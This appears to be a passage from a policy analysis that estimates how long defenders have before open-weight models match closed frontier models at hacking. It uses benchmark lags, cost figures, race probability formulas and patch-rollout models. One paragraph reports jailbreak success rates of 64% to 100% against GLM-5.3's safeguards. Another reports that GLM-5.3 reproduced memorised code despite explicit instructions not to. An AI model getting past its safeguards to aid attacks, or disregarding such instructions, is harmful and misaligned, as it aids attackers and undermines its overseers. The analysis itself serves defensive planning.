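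The estimates probably disagree mostly because they are based on different tests. The June version of Epoch AI's index used about 15 benchmarks, most of them about building exploits, and included AISI's simulated networks and Irregular's scenarios. Epoch AI took many of the scores from developers' own reports or read them off published graphs. Some benchmarks allowed one attempt per task, and others allowed eight or more. A model's unusual strength in one area is less likely to distort a combined index than a single benchmark, but the index also includes the inconsistencies of its sources.

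### Tests that show almost no lag

Two studies from November 2026 found open-weight models much closer to closed ones. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, tested them on two simulated corporate networks. The way into the first was a public website, while the second required breaking into one company's network to reach another's. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reported that an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average. The best model completed 81%. t3n's *Hacking-Skills* (2026) identified the best model as GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a hacking model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners.

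Eight points is a small difference, but two scenarios are too few to establish a general lag. The models also followed multi-stage instructions. If those instructions laid out part of the attack, the models had less planning to do than in "The Last Ones", where planning may have been one of the things that held GLM-5.2 back.

The security company A Security tested how well models find and exploit flaws in websites. It built the websites for the test and planted 14 vulnerabilities in each, along with realistic defences such as firewalls and limits on how fast a visitor can send requests. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the vulnerabilities in every run, and GLM-5.3 found 86%. Both matched or beat all five closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The best of those, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also found 86%.

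Each website had 14 vulnerabilities, so the difference between 86% and 93% is one vulnerability. The test included no model from Anthropic, and all the models worked inside A Security's own system of four cooperating agents. Because that system does part of the work, it may hide differences between the models. An important strength of the test is that no model could have seen the websites in training.

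Irregular planted vulnerabilities in existing open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that it examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, although in some of them it had found the flaw before doing so. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular explicitly told it not to. Closed models also remember open-source code, so it is unclear whether memorization makes the measured lag too short or too long.

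| Evaluation (2026) | Open-weight model | Test | Lag or result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months | Little effort to get the best out of the model |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 32-step network attack | Just under 7 months | Few simulated networks, no active defenders |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Several hacking benchmarks combined | About 4 months | Relies on public benchmarks |
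| UK AISI and CAISI, July | Kimi K3 | ExploitBench and the 32-step attack | Well behind, no figure in months | Only a few tests |
| Fasano and colleagues, September | GLM-5.3 | Complete exploits on ExploitBench | Under 5 months | Anthropic competes with Z.ai |
| Lee and Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Index of many benchmarks | 6 to 7 months | Combines results from different testers |
| Irregular, in Pogorelec, October | GLM-5.3 | 13 long attacks | Completed 3, no figure in months | Closed models faced somewhat different tests |
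| Vals AI, in The Geek, November | A DeepSeek model | Two simulated networks | 73% against 81% | Only two scenarios |
| A Security, in Infosecurity Magazine, November | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 | Planted website vulnerabilities | No lag behind the five closed models | No Anthropic model, shared agent system |

### Why the results differ

The length of the attack matters because mistakes accumulate. Suppose a model must complete 32 steps in a row, cannot retry a step, and has the same chance of success at each one. A model with a 98% chance per step finishes the attack about 52% of the time, while one with a 95% chance finishes only 19% of the time, even though the two would look almost the same on a test of single steps. Real models can retry, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it helps explain why GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's tasks and almost seven months behind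 on its network.

A larger token budget helps only a model that can use it. In "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model, but stalled a few steps later. More tokens might not have got it much further.

Scores also depend on the software that gives the model its tools, returns the results of its commands and may prompt it to continue when it stops. CAISI used such prompting when it ran ExploitBench in early July, but GLM-5.2 still scored lower than in CAISI's joint test with AISI later that month (21.4% versus 24.4%). The three-point difference is more than a third of Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 in the joint test.

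Testers also disagree about what counts as success. Irregular counted a scenario as complete if GLM-5.3 finished it once, which can overstate an unreliable model's ability. But one success may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If Kimi K3 has a 10% chance of finishing "The Last Ones" on each attempt, it has about a 65% chance of finishing at least once in ten independent attempts. The 10% estimate comes from a single success in ten runs, so the true chance could be below 1% or above 40%. In a real network, failed attempts might also alert the defenders.

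Most of the official comparisons test closed models as a trusted defender might use them. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores. An attacker who uses the public version gets less help than these scores suggest. Attackers can use nearly all of the measured ability of open-weight models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Fasano and colleagues' simulated attacks, but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

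### What an attack costs

Open-weight models are usually cheaper to run, so an attacker can make more attempts for the same money. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that one run of "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. One Opus run would therefore cost about as much as 70 DeepSeek runs. AISI also compared pairs of models on short tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, whose prices may differ.

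Vals AI found a similar gap in November. An attack cost $17 to $46 in tokens with GPT-6 Sol and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek. Rayan Krishnan, the head of Vals AI, thinks the low price also gives defenders a strong reason to use open-weight models.

Open models aren't always cheaper. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per confirmed vulnerability, but GLM-5.3 cost $10.49, more than the cheapest closed model at $9.54. These figures exclude the cost of other parts of the system, such as the initial search for leads.

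The cost of a complete exploit varies widely with how much the attacker already knows. Fasano and colleagues gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, public information about two known vulnerabilities. It combined the two vulnerabilities into a working Chrome exploit with 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of computing and $20.40 in token charges. Epoch AI put the cost of turning published Firefox fixes into exploits at roughly $1,000 each. Either sum is small for a criminal group, so token prices are unlikely to delay an attacker much for models of this quality.

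### How fast closed rivals catch up

Closed developers can match each other much faster than open-weight developers can match them. When AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, it expected other developers to build models with similar abilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and AISI later ranked both models' gains among the largest it had seen. Some commentators concluded that Mythos Preview had no real lead.

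Epoch AI found that early comparisons of GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview had partly used the wrong version of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was very close to an early version that some testers had used, but the version that Project Glasswing's members received was much stronger. That version was about seven months ahead of the trend, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, so OpenAI was four or five months of normal progress behind. Both estimates are uncertain, and their confidence intervals overlap. Several of the first benchmarks used were also too easy to separate the two models. On "Cooling Tower", another of AISI's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten runs, while every other model AISI had tested failed all ten.

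By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on "The Last Ones", ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*. OpenAI therefore took little more than three months to overtake Anthropic on that test. In their assessment of Kimi K3, AISI and CAISI counted four publicly released closed models that had completed the attack at least once. The best two completed it in six and seven of their ten runs.

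Other closed developers took longer. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed none of their runs on Irregular's benchmark, where Mythos Preview completed 29.2%. Google did not succeed until the autumn, with Gemini 4 Argon. A closed model helps attackers less than an open-weight model does, as long as its developer keeps effective safeguards in place. But once several companies' models have the same ability, an attacker needs to get past only one company's safeguards.

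## When the lead time starts and when it ends

The lags measured so far run from one model's release to another's, while defenders' lead time starts with defenders' access and ends when a particular attacker has an adequate substitute. To convert a release-date lag into a lead time, an analyst therefore has to correct both ends:

lead time = release-date lag + defenders' early access + attacker's extra delay

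Defenders' early access is the time they had the closed model before its release, and it is negative if they got the model only after the release. The attacker's extra delay is the time from the open-weight release until the attacker can run that model or one as good. It is negative if the attacker gets a substitute before the open-weight release, for example by theft or because a weaker model is enough.

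### The start date

A developer often has a new model for months before anyone else does. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put the time between the end of GPT-4's training and its release at 218 days. That is about seven months, as long as many of the lags measured for open-weight models in 2026.

Cloutier and colleagues assume that training of Claude Mythos Preview ended in mid-February 2026. On that assumption, 114 days passed before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, which they treat as the public release. The members of Project Glasswing got Mythos Preview on 7 April, so they waited about 51 days and then had the ability to themselves for about 63 days.

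The choice of start date greatly changes the estimated lead time. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview's number of complete exploits on ExploitBench about six months after the assumed end of training, under five months after 7 April, and under three months after the June release. Counting from 7 April gives the lead time of Glasswing's members. An organisation that had to wait for the public release had less than three months, and only if the public model's safeguards allowed the same defensive work.

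The date of internal completion is still useful because it is roughly the earliest day a thief could take the finished model, and because it shows how much sooner the developer could have shared the model with defenders. But the date is hard to establish, since developers rarely publish it and may keep improving a model after the main training run, as the weaker early version of Mythos Preview shows. Lead time should start when defenders get the version that has the ability in question.

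Governments may need a separate start date. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) count society's time to prepare from the day a developer tells its government about a dangerous capability. When they wrote, the British and American institutes assessed models only before external release and could not track models that companies used internally. Clymer, Duan and colleagues recommend that developers disclose dangerous capabilities quickly and suggest that governments test internal models continuously. Their main worry is that AI systems will speed up AI research inside a company, and that capabilities will improve before anyone outside notices.

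A public announcement matters most to defenders who don't have access to the model. After the announcement, a hospital can start on ordinary precautions, such as checking its backups, before it can use the model. Attackers also learn from the announcement that the capability exists and which model to copy.

### The end date

In this invented example, the end date depends on the attacker. A developer finishes a model internally at month 0, then announces it and gives it to selected defenders at month 2. An open-weight model matches it at month 8, and a model small enough to run on one consumer graphics card matches it at month 14. The release-date lag, counted from the announcement to the open-weight match, is six months.

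A criminal group with rented servers can use the open-weight model almost as soon as it comes out, at month 8. A person with one graphics card has to wait until month 14. A state may not have to wait for the release. Suppose the company that publishes the model finished it at month 6 and let its government use it from then on.

| Attacker | Gets a substitute at | Lead if defenders get access at month 2 | Lead if defenders get access at month 4 |
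|---|---|---|---|
| State | Month 6 | 4 months | 2 months |
| Criminal group with rented servers | Month 8 | 6 months | 4 months |
| Person with one graphics card | Month 14 | 12 months | 10 months |

Counting from month 0 would put defenders' lead over the criminal group at eight months, when it is actually six. Delaying defenders' access to month 4 shortens their lead over every attacker by two months, which is half of their lead over the state but only a sixth of their lead over the person with one card. The release-date lag is six months with or without the delay because the announcement date is the same, so a published lag would not show the loss.

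The state's date is the least certain of the three. If the state steals the weights at month 1, it has the model before the defenders do, and their lead is minus one month if they get access at month 2 or minus three if they get it at month 4. The criminal group's date would also be earlier if a weaker model were good enough, as in the browser maker example.

### The hardware delay

An open-weight model is of little use to an attacker who lacks the hardware to run it, and Kimi K3 is one of the largest. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) lists 2.8 trillion parameters in files totalling 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more accelerators (specialised AI chips), which seems like a serious obstacle for a criminal group.

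But 64 is a recommendation for serving the model efficiently. Hyperstack, which rents out such chips, explains that large groups of chips with fast connections run the model more efficiently, which matters most to a company with many customers. Moonshot has not published a minimum (Northflank, 2026). vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published on the day the weights came out, gives a command for running the model on eight chips with free software. AMD confirmed that eight of its MI355X chips were enough. With eight chips, each has to hold almost 200 gigabytes of the model.

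A group that can rent one such server therefore has almost no hardware delay. Buying one would be harder. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* gives a price of over $25,000 for a single H100, an older data-centre chip, compared with about $2,000 for a new consumer card. A consumer card has at most 32 gigabytes of memory, so just storing Kimi K3 would take 49 cards. A person with one card has to wait for a much smaller model that is equally good.

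For its August 2025 estimate of this wait, Epoch AI assumed that the whole model, compressed to about half a byte per parameter, had to fit in the card's memory along with working memory for 8,000 tokens of text. That left room for about 28 billion parameters on NVIDIA's RTX 4090 and about 40 billion on the newer RTX 5090. Epoch AI then fitted one trend line to the scores of the best models under these limits and another to those of the best models of any size, and measured the average distance between the lines.

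The lag was 6.3 months on the Intelligence Index, 7.3 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro and 7.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. On GPQA-Diamond, for instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54% in June 2024, and less than six months later Microsoft's Phi 4, which fits easily on one card, scored 57.5%.

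These lags are measured from the release of the closed model, so adding them to the open-weight lag would count the same months twice. The best open-weight models of any size were about three months behind at the time, so the hardware delay itself was roughly three to nine months. The invented example uses six months.

The wait is probably longer for hacking. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks. Long tasks also need more working memory. Going from 8,000 to 20,000 tokens raises it from about 6.6 to 15 gibibytes, and by the same arithmetic the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 shrinks from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. But an attacker who can tolerate slow output can run a larger model by keeping part of it in the computer's ordinary memory. Epoch AI thinks such techniques would shorten the lag modestly.

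No comparable measurement from 2026 has replaced Epoch AI's, but the practitioner Ahmad Osman gave some newer indications in a talk that AI Engineer (2026) published. He said that in the summer of 2025, a model that could work inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, needed at least four consumer cards. A year later, one card could run a better model. He expects one RTX 5090 to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026 on AISI's short hacking tasks, so a single consumer card would reach that level almost two years after the closed models did. This is one person's forecast, and he thinks it could happen sooner, but it is a reason not to assume that Epoch AI's six to twelve months apply to difficult hacking.

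The price of reaching a given benchmark score with frontier models also fell by a factor of five to ten each year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). If that held for hacking, the simulated network attack that cost AISI $46 per run with GLM-5.2 would cost $5 to $9 a year later. At $46 the price hardly delays an attack on a bank, but cheaper runs would make it worthwhile to attack many small businesses whose data is worth little. A small business can therefore have a longer lead time than a bank, even against the same criminal group.

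A person with one graphics card can also rent a server or pay a company that hosts the open-weight model, but this leaves payment records and gives the company a chance to notice the abuse. The consumer-hardware date is best understood as the date after which an attacker can work without any outside company being able to see it.

### Gaps that are still open

Researchers can measure a lag in two directions. A backward-looking lag is the time since closed models first reached the level of today's best open-weight model. Epoch AI reported an average backward-looking lag of four months in May 2026. A forward-looking lag is the time open-weight models will take to reach the level of today's best closed model. Defenders who have just received a new model need the forward-looking lag, but nobody can observe it until an open-weight model catches up.

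The same pair of models can give both a backward-looking and a forward-looking lag. DeepSeek R1 matched several of o1-preview's scores after 4.3 months. That is the backward-looking lag for January 2025, when R1 came out, and the forward-looking lag for September 2024, when o1-preview came out. If lags stay constant, the difference hardly matters. If they are growing, a backward-looking figure will underestimate defenders' lead time, and if they are shrinking, it will overestimate it.

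Cloutier and colleagues count forward from leading closed models. On their own mix of benchmarks, an updated version of R1 overtook o1-preview after 8.5 months, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six months. They divide the history of language models into three eras and conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each era. This is a weak basis for a forecast, since there are only three eras, each has its own benchmarks, and they drew the boundaries afterwards. The measured lag also depends heavily on the tests used, and for o1-preview it was 4.3 months on some and 8.5 months on others.

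A gap can also persist in practice after it closes on benchmarks. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 in the same analysis, less than two months after Fable 5 came out, but Cloutier and colleagues say they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

Averaging only the gaps that have closed makes the forward-looking lag look too short, because long gaps are left out until they close. Suppose three gaps closed after 4, 5 and 6 months, and two others are still open after 8 and 10 months. The closed gaps average 5 months. Even if an open-weight model closed both open gaps today, the average of all five would be 6.6 months.

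The Kaplan-Meier method deals with this problem. Medical researchers use it to estimate survival times when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. For gaps, it works out the share that stay open past each month in which one closed:

- At 4 months, one of the five gaps closes, so 4/5 or 80% stay open.
- At 5 months, one of the remaining four closes, so 3/4 of the 80% stay open, which is 60%.
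- At 6 months, one of the remaining three closes, so 2/3 of the 60% stay open, which is 40%.

The median is 6 months, the first point at which at least half of the gaps have closed. Including the two gaps that are still open raises the estimate by a month, even though nobody knows how long they will last.

In this case the answer is the middle value of the five gaps, because both open gaps have lasted longer than 6 months. The method is more useful when some open gaps are recent. If the gap that had been open for 8 months had been open for only 4.5, it would count among the five gaps at 4 months and then drop out of the calculation. The share still open would be 80% after 4 months, 53% after 5 and 27% after 6, so the median would still be 6 months. Treating the recent gap as if it had closed at 4.5 months would give a median of 5 months.

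The method assumes that open gaps are no different from closed ones that have lasted equally long. But the abilities that open-weight models have not yet matched may be the hardest to copy, which would make the true median longer than the estimate. If open-weight developers are getting faster, however, old gaps make the estimate too long for a new model. One strong release can also close several gaps at once, so five gaps may provide much less information than five independent ones would. Even an accurate median is risky to plan around, since one of the five gaps in the example closed after only four months.

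### Calendar lag and catch-up time

All of these lags come from a period when the leading developers kept improving their models. If the leader paused, the time a rival needs to catch up would differ from these lags. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper about agreements between two countries to pause AI development, distinguishes calendar lag from catch-up time. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the rival's present level. The catch-up time is the number of months the leader could pause and still be ahead.

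In Gan's model a rival improves in two ways. Its own research adds a certain amount of capability each month, and diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader, closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. If the rival's own research proceeds at a constant speed a, diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, and the gap is G when the leader stops, the catch-up time is

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

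For example, suppose the rival is 30 points behind, gains 1 point a month from its own research and closes 13% of the gap each month through diffusion. At first it gains 1 + 3.9 = 4.9 points a month. If the leader improves at the same speed, the calendar lag is 30/4.9, or about six months. If the leader stops, the rival gains less each month because there is less left to learn. When the gap has shrunk to 10 points, the rival gains only 2.3 points a month. By the formula, closing the full 30 points takes about 12 months.

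A pause can therefore lengthen defenders' lead on a model they already have, but they get no stronger model while it lasts. The rival reaches the leader's present level in about six months if the leader keeps going, and in 12 months if the leader stops. Slowing down has a similar but smaller effect. If the leader slows to 2 points a month, the rival never overtakes it, but the gap shrinks towards about 8 points. With that gap, the leader could stop for only about five months before losing its lead.

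The calendar lag is misleading during a pause because it grows while the leader's advantage disappears. Just before the rival catches up, the calendar lag is 12 months, because the leader reached that level 12 months earlier. The mismatch is greater if both sides pause. Gan assumes that each side keeps adding computing power, so a rival that secretly restarts can close the same gap faster. In the main scenario, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Over those two years, the calendar lag grows from six months to 30.

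A rival that depends less on diffusion also catches up sooner. In Gan's model, a rival that is six months behind, has the same computing power as the leader, and learns nothing from it catches up in 4.4 months rather than six, because computing power has grown since the leader made the same progress. How much a pause would help defenders therefore depends on how much of the rival's progress comes from the leader.

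Gan describes the figures as a scenario. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model reproduces them only if diffusion supplies 81% of the rival's initial progress, a share nobody has measured. The paper is also about two countries, and open-weight developers may learn from closed ones at a different rate.

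## The chance that a defence is in place in time

Nobody knows in advance when an attacker will get a substitute or how long a defence will take to build, so a lead of six months is at best an average. Commey therefore treats a defender-first window as a race and calculates the chance that defenders win. The race starts when selected defenders get the model. They win if their protection is in place before attackers get an adequate substitute and before the model's scheduled public release.

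### The race formula

The calculation uses three quantities:

- μ, the rate at which defenders put protection in place;
- λ, the rate at which attackers get a substitute;
- τ, the length of the window before the scheduled release.

Both rates are hazard rates, meaning the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Commey assumes both stay constant, in which case the average time until an event is one divided by its rate. If μ is 4 a year, defenders take a quarter of a year on average.

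Defenders win at a given moment t if they finish then and neither side has finished earlier. The chance that neither has finished by t is e^(−(μ+λ)t), and the chance that defenders finish in the next short interval dt is μ dt. Multiplying the two and adding up over every moment until τ gives the chance of success:

P = ∫₀^τ μ e^(−(μ+λ)t) dt = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The fraction μ/(μ+λ) is the chance that defenders would finish first if the race ran until somebody finished. The part in brackets is the chance that somebody has finished by τ. A longer window moves the part in brackets towards 1 but doesn't change the fraction, so P can never be higher than the fraction.

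Commey uses this formula to show that a long window can be of almost no use to defenders. If μ is 0.5 a year and λ is 4 a year, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. The fraction is 0.5/4.5, or 1/9. With a one-year window the part in brackets is 0.989, so P is about 0.11. Keeping the model private forever would raise P only to 1/9, a gain of about a tenth of a percentage point. If defenders also averaged three months, the same one-year window would give them about an even chance.

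A less extreme case is closer to the lags measured in 2026. If defenders take three months on average, attackers take six, and the developer never releases the model, P is (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/6), or 0.67. Without a scheduled release, the formula simplifies to the attackers' average time divided by the sum of the two averages, here 6/(6+3).

In this case the defenders' chance of winning depends only on the ratio of the two average times, so halving the deployment time helps as much as doubling the lag. Defenders who take 1.5 months on average against attackers who take six win with probability 6/7.5, or 0.80. The probability is the same, 12/15, for defenders who take three months against attackers who take 12.

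A scheduled release breaks this equivalence, because slowing attackers down doesn't move the release date.

| Scheduled release | Defenders 3 months, attackers 6 | Deployment time halved | Attackers' time doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 months | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| After 6 months | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Never | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With a two-month window, faster deployment raises the chance that a defence is in place in time by 23 percentage points, while slower attackers raise it by only three. A developer that plans a short window would do better to spend money on helping its partners install fixes than on making the model harder to copy, unless theft would cause other damage.

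P is also a crude measure of harm, because it counts a defence that arrives a day late and one that arrives a year late equally as failures. Under constant rates, defenders who are late need another three months on average, however long they have already been working. They are late a third of the time, so the average exposure across all cases is one month.

### When the rates are not constant

A constant rate means that an attacker who has not yet succeeded has the same chance of succeeding in each month. If attackers take six months on average to get a substitute, 15% would have one after one month and 39% after three. These early successes account for most of the cases in which a defence is not in place in time.

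Suppose the lag is exactly six months and defenders work at the same speed as before. The probability that they finish in time is then 1 − e^(−6/3), or 0.86. This is higher than the earlier 0.67, even though the average lag is the same, because nobody catches up in less than six months.

For a given average arrival date, any uncertainty about when the attacker's substitute arrives lowers the defenders' chance of finishing first. If it is equally likely to arrive at month 2 or month 10, defenders finish first in 49% of cases with the early date and 96% with the late one, or 73% overall. Defenders gain less from a date four months after the month 6 average than they lose from one four months before it, because most have already finished by month 6.

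The constant rate suits theft, leaks and access bought through intermediaries, because a thief might succeed in any month and a month without a theft does not make the next one more likely. A fixed lag is a better approximation for an attacker who waits for an open-weight release. The developer has to do the research, train the model and test it, so it is very unlikely to match the frontier model in the first few weeks. Most estimates of the lag for hacking in 2026 fell between four and seven months.

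Distillation lies between the two. Collecting the outputs and training on them takes time, so the rate starts near zero and rises. For such cases, Commey suggests a Weibull distribution, which allows the rate to rise or fall over time. If the rate rises in proportion to the time elapsed and the average is still six months, defenders who take three months on average finish first with probability 0.79.

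Many attackers can both wait for an open-weight release and try to steal the model in the meantime. The race formula covers this case if τ is taken as the date of the open-weight match and λ as the rate of theft alone. With a match at exactly six months, theft after 24 months on average and deployment after three, P is 0.80. The risk of theft has lowered it from 0.86. (The next section combines several such routes by adding their rates.)

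The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful for defenders. Writing and testing a fix takes some minimum time, so very quick deployments are rarer than a constant rate implies. If deployment takes exactly three months, rather than three on average, and attackers succeed at a constant rate after an average of six months, P falls from 0.67 to 0.61. If attackers also take exactly six months, P rises to 1.

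| Deployment time | Attackers' time | Chance that defenders win |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, average 3 months | Constant rate, average 6 months | 0.67 |
| Constant rate, average 3 months | Exactly 6 months | 0.86 |
| Exactly 3 months | Constant rate, average 6 months | 0.61 |
| Exactly 3 months | Exactly 6 months | 1.00 |

A planner who knows both averages perfectly could therefore still expect anything from 61% to certainty.

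*The Oracle's Gambit* breaks deployment into steps. In each one-week round, the defender tries to find a flaw, write a patch, test it or ship it, and every step except shipping can fail. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. With the success rates that the paper assigns to Claude Mythos Preview, a defender needs about ten weeks on average to ship a patch for one flaw and an attacker about seven weeks to have an exploit ready, even though both use the same model. Five instances of GPT-5.1, each playing a different kind of security expert, estimated these rates from benchmark results. But defenders do have more steps to complete, so they will usually finish later than attackers who start at the same time.

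### From one deployment to many

Commey's formula describes one representative deployment, but most defences involve installing the same fix on many machines. Suppose that once a fix is out, half of the unpatched machines install it every two months. Half are still exposed after two months, a quarter after four and an eighth after six. The share still exposed after t months is (1/2)^(t/2).

This pace corresponds to an average wait of 2.9 months per machine, almost the same as the three-month deployment time in the examples above. The pace is also plausible. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's role in finding and fixing vulnerabilities, cites evidence that companies can take more than six months to install a patch for client software on 90% of their machines. At the pace in the example, this would take 6.6 months.

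For many machines, P is the average share that have the fix when attackers get their substitute. The actual share may be far from that average, because attackers get the substitute on the same date for all the machines. If they get it after one month, 29% of the machines have the fix, and after a year, 98% do.

The last machines to get the fix matter most because an attacker often needs only one way in. A company with 1,000 machines still has 125 exposed after six months. Any particular machine has a 95% chance of having the fix after just under nine months, but it takes about 29 months to reach a 95% chance that all 1,000 have it.

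The second figure follows from a result proved for attacks on AI systems in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026). If there are N possible attacks, and testers have at least a chance ε of finding and repairing each remaining one in each round, the chance that any remain after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t. The number of rounds needed to be confident that none remain therefore grows with the logarithm of N. The same calculation applies to machines, with a round of two months and ε equal to one half. Majumdar and Chavan also assume that every repair works and that later updates never undo it, which is optimistic for software.

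The pace will probably slow over time, because organisations with automatic updates finish early, while those with old equipment, few staff or systems they cannot switch off take longer. Suppose 80% of machines are in a fast group, where half of the remaining exposed machines are fixed every month, and 20% are in a slow group, where half are fixed every six months. After six months, 11% of all machines are still exposed, slightly fewer than the one eighth in the simple example. After a year, 5% are exposed, compared with 1.6% in the simple example. A planner who assumed that exposure would fall by the same proportion in the second six months as in the first would predict about a quarter of the exposure that actually remained after a year.

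The number of attackers may also grow while a flaw remains unpatched. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models this growth as a branching process, in which each active attacker can attract others. It therefore argues that averages such as the typical time to patch miss much of the danger. If the number of attackers doubled every two months while the number of exposed machines halved, each remaining machine would face eight times as many attackers after six months. The growth may not continue, and in a second version of the model attackers eventually lose interest.

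*The Oracle's Gambit* is more optimistic about the last machines to be patched. It assumes that coverage rises in a straight line to 100% after nine weeks, based on an industry average of 63 days to fix a flaw. But some machines take longer than the average. If each unpatched machine were equally likely to be fixed on any given day, and the average wait were 63 days, 37% would still be exposed on day 63. The model therefore probably understates both the damage after a patch ships and the value of shipping early.

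### The older problem of when to disclose a flaw

Security researchers faced a similar timing problem long before AI could find vulnerabilities. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately, then waits a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before publishing the details. If the period is too short, attackers learn of the flaw before a fix exists. If it is too long, the maker has little reason to hurry, and somebody else may find the flaw in the meantime.

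Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, analysed how long this protected period should be. In their model, a public body sets the period and the maker then decides when to release its patch. The best period is longer than zero but limited. Commey considers the defender-first window to have the same structure, with the attacker's search for a substitute model replacing the independent rediscovery of the flaw, and the selected defenders' deployment replacing the maker's patch.

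Defenders used to have a much better chance of fixing a flaw before an attacker could find it. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held, unknown vulnerabilities each year. At that rate, the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw within 90 days is about 1.4%. If an attacker takes six months on average to get a substitute model, and the rate is constant, the chance of having one within 90 days is 39%. The attacker can also use the substitute to look for every flaw that defenders have not yet fixed, whereas each rediscovery endangers only one.

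*The Oracle's Gambit* lists three conditions that make disclosure deadlines work: attackers do not already know about the flaw, the maker can patch it before anyone rediscovers it, and turning a published patch into an exploit takes longer than installing the patch. It argues that AI makes all three less likely to hold, because many people can now find the same flaw with little effort and models can turn patches into exploits within hours. Public records do not yet show this effect. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, but neither the time from report to fix nor the time from disclosure to attack had changed noticeably.

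Arora and colleagues add to the race formula the effect of a deadline on how fast people work. In Commey's formula the deployment rate μ does not depend on the length of the window, so a longer window always raises P. Suppose defenders average three months and attackers six. A six-month window gives a P of 0.63, and a three-month window gives 0.52. But if the shorter window made defenders work twice as fast, P would be 0.73. It is unknown whether a deadline has this effect on the recipients of an AI model. The effect may be weak where the delay comes from customers who install fixes slowly, since the deadline puts no direct pressure on them.

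A later model by Canann, *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, adds users who decide whether an update is worth the trouble of installing. Canann concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when attackers can search for unknown flaws with little effort. If the search takes a lot of effort, they may not attack until an update shows them where to look, which harms users who skipped the update. If it takes little effort, they attack anyway, and the update protects those who install it. By this reasoning, defenders who hold back a fix to avoid revealing a flaw no longer have a reason to do so once attackers have an adequate substitute for the frontier model, because attackers can then search easily.

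*The Oracle's Gambit* also calculates a best window for the release of Mythos Preview: 12 weeks when the two sides compete over one flaw, which is close to the traditional 90 days, and 24 weeks when they compete over two. Both figures depend on the penalty that the paper assigns to each week of delay, which it could not base on data, so neither is a recommendation. The doubling is more informative. It happens because the defender can work on only one flaw at a time, and real defenders have far more than two.

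### What nobody has measured

The formula needs two rates that nobody knows. Commey lists them among six quantities that a release decision depends on and that remain unmeasured:

1. how long capable attackers need to get an adequate substitute by any route;
2. how long different defenders need to get a substitute that they can legally use, and what it costs them;
3. how long it takes to get from access to the model to tested protection in use, including how widely this time varies;
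4. how many attackers could act only if the model were easy for anyone to get, and how much harm they would do;
5. how much extra protection results when more defenders take part, and whether it is cheaper to turn the model's ability into attacks or into protection;
6. how often a developer's safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive data on their own systems.

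The race formula uses only items 1 and 3, as λ and μ. The other items matter for choosing how to release a model, a larger question than whether one group of defenders finishes in time.

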